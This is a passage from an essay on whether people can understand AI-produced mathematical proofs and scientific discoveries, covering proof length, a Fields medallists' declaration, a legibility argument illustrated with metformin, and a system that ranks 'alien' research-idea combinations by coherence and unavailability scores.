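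Most of that length was unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Alpöge later described the page count as a joke and admitted that the code was full of garbage. The proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000. At 50 lines a page, the original would have filled 340,000 pages and the shortest version about 1,520. Mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal were beginning to understand the proof.

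The Hookers imagined a machine that would print hundreds of pages about gravity when one line would do. Something similar has now happened in mathematics, where the first version of a machine's proof can be hundreds of times longer than necessary. A shorter formal proof isn't always clearer, because people can save lines by packing several steps into one. If even the shortest explanation runs to a thousand pages, the proof may belong with the concepts that are too complex to hold in mind without tools, and different mathematicians could understand different parts of it.

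### What mathematicians want from a proof

On September 11, 2026, before any of these four AI proofs came out, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They concede that language models have improved dramatically and can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics (Digi24, *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*). But they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*).

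In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas that others could study. The medallists' argument depends on this connection, which AI has weakened. In July 2026, for instance, an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. The disproof was a single counterexample, a formula that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. There are a great many formulas of this type, and machines can try far more of them than people can. There was little in this result for mathematicians to understand, so their lack of new insight isn't evidence of a limit in the human mind.

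The medallists also worry about the "mass production" of proofs, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi counts 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, in OpenAI's release of October 6. They came from trying about 4,000 problems, and each solution took an average of three hours of computing. If one specialist needed a month to understand each group, all 372 would take 31 years, so people could fall far behind even if they could understand every proof.

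Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expects the meaning of "understanding" to change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, runs to thousands of pages, and is too large for any individual to fully absorb. He thinks it may similarly take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. The comparison is fair, but the classification grew slowly and people understood the parts they wrote, whereas nobody initially understands any part of a proof that a machine produces all at once.

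### The legibility problem

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), computational biologist Matthew Carter worries that AI systems will make scientific discoveries that people cannot understand. He separates this problem from the study of what happens inside neural networks. The systems' outputs may use concepts that don't match ours or be written for other AI systems to read. He proposes new places to store AI-generated findings and a "translation layer" between human and machine science, including systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them.

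Carter's main analogy is with chess programs whose moves people can't fully explain, though four grandmasters got better at finding some of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. He also cites the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions replace a field's basic concepts. Germ theory and quantum mechanics each required scientists to learn new concepts. Such changes took generations in the past, and Carter fears that AI could compress them into months. But these cases show that people can learn very unfamiliar concepts given time, so they support a worry about speed more than a worry about concepts that nobody could ever grasp.

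Carter's own example of metformin suggests that people can use discoveries they cannot interpret, though he claims they can't. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over more than 70 years, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors need to know whom it helps, at what dose and with what side effects, and they can learn this from clinical trials. A trial can show that a drug works without showing why, much as Lean can verify a proof without explaining it. Carter allows that legibility is a matter of degree, and the way people found and tested metformin is well documented. Still, people could safely use a drug that an AI system proposed for reasons nobody could follow, if the trials went well.

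Scientists usually want more than a working drug. Krenn proposes that a machine with real understanding should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. A successful drug trial would not meet this higher standard.

### Ideas that nobody was likely to have

Scientists can also miss an idea because nobody in their field knows all the things it combines. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system to search for such ideas. They collected 16,068 papers on language models and used a language model to extract short statements of the methods in each. They then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms", which are ideas that many papers share. The average paper contained between three and four of them.

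They then trained two models. The first gives a combination of atoms a coherence score, C, according to how plausibly the atoms could appear together in one paper. The second compares the combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. If no group of authors has a background close to it, the combination gets a high unavailability score, U. After putting both scores on a common scale, the system ranks each combination by

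F = (1 − β) × C + β × U.

Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, so unavailability counted for more than coherence. An idea with a coherence of 1 and an unavailability of 2 would score 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7. A more conventional idea, with a coherence of 3 and an unavailability of 0, would score 0.9. The system scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the best 300. A language model then turned each of those 300 sets into a short research proposal.

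These proposals were more varied than those from leading language models that were simply asked for new ideas, and human experts rated them about as highly as the best of the others. Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only material from before 2025, to test whether it would pick combinations that researchers published in 2025. When it chose less than 1 per cent of the possible combinations, it found published ones 35.9 times as often as chance would. For strictly novel combinations, the figure was 3.24, even when the system gave weight to unavailability.

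The test shows that the scores help predict which ideas will work. But it can only count ideas that researchers thought of within a year, so it provides little evidence about ideas they would never have reached on their own.

Artiles and colleagues call the ideas "alien" because the current research community is unlikely to propose them, though they note that the ideas may look obvious in hindsight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word differently. Every atom comes from papers that people wrote, and the language model describes the result in ordinary English. A researcher might never have thought of combining three particular methods but could understand the proposal in a few minutes. The system could not have suggested anything like the new code in the Unique Games proof, because it only combines ideas that several papers already share. A search for ideas beyond human understanding would have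 to allow new building blocks and then test whether people could learn to use them.
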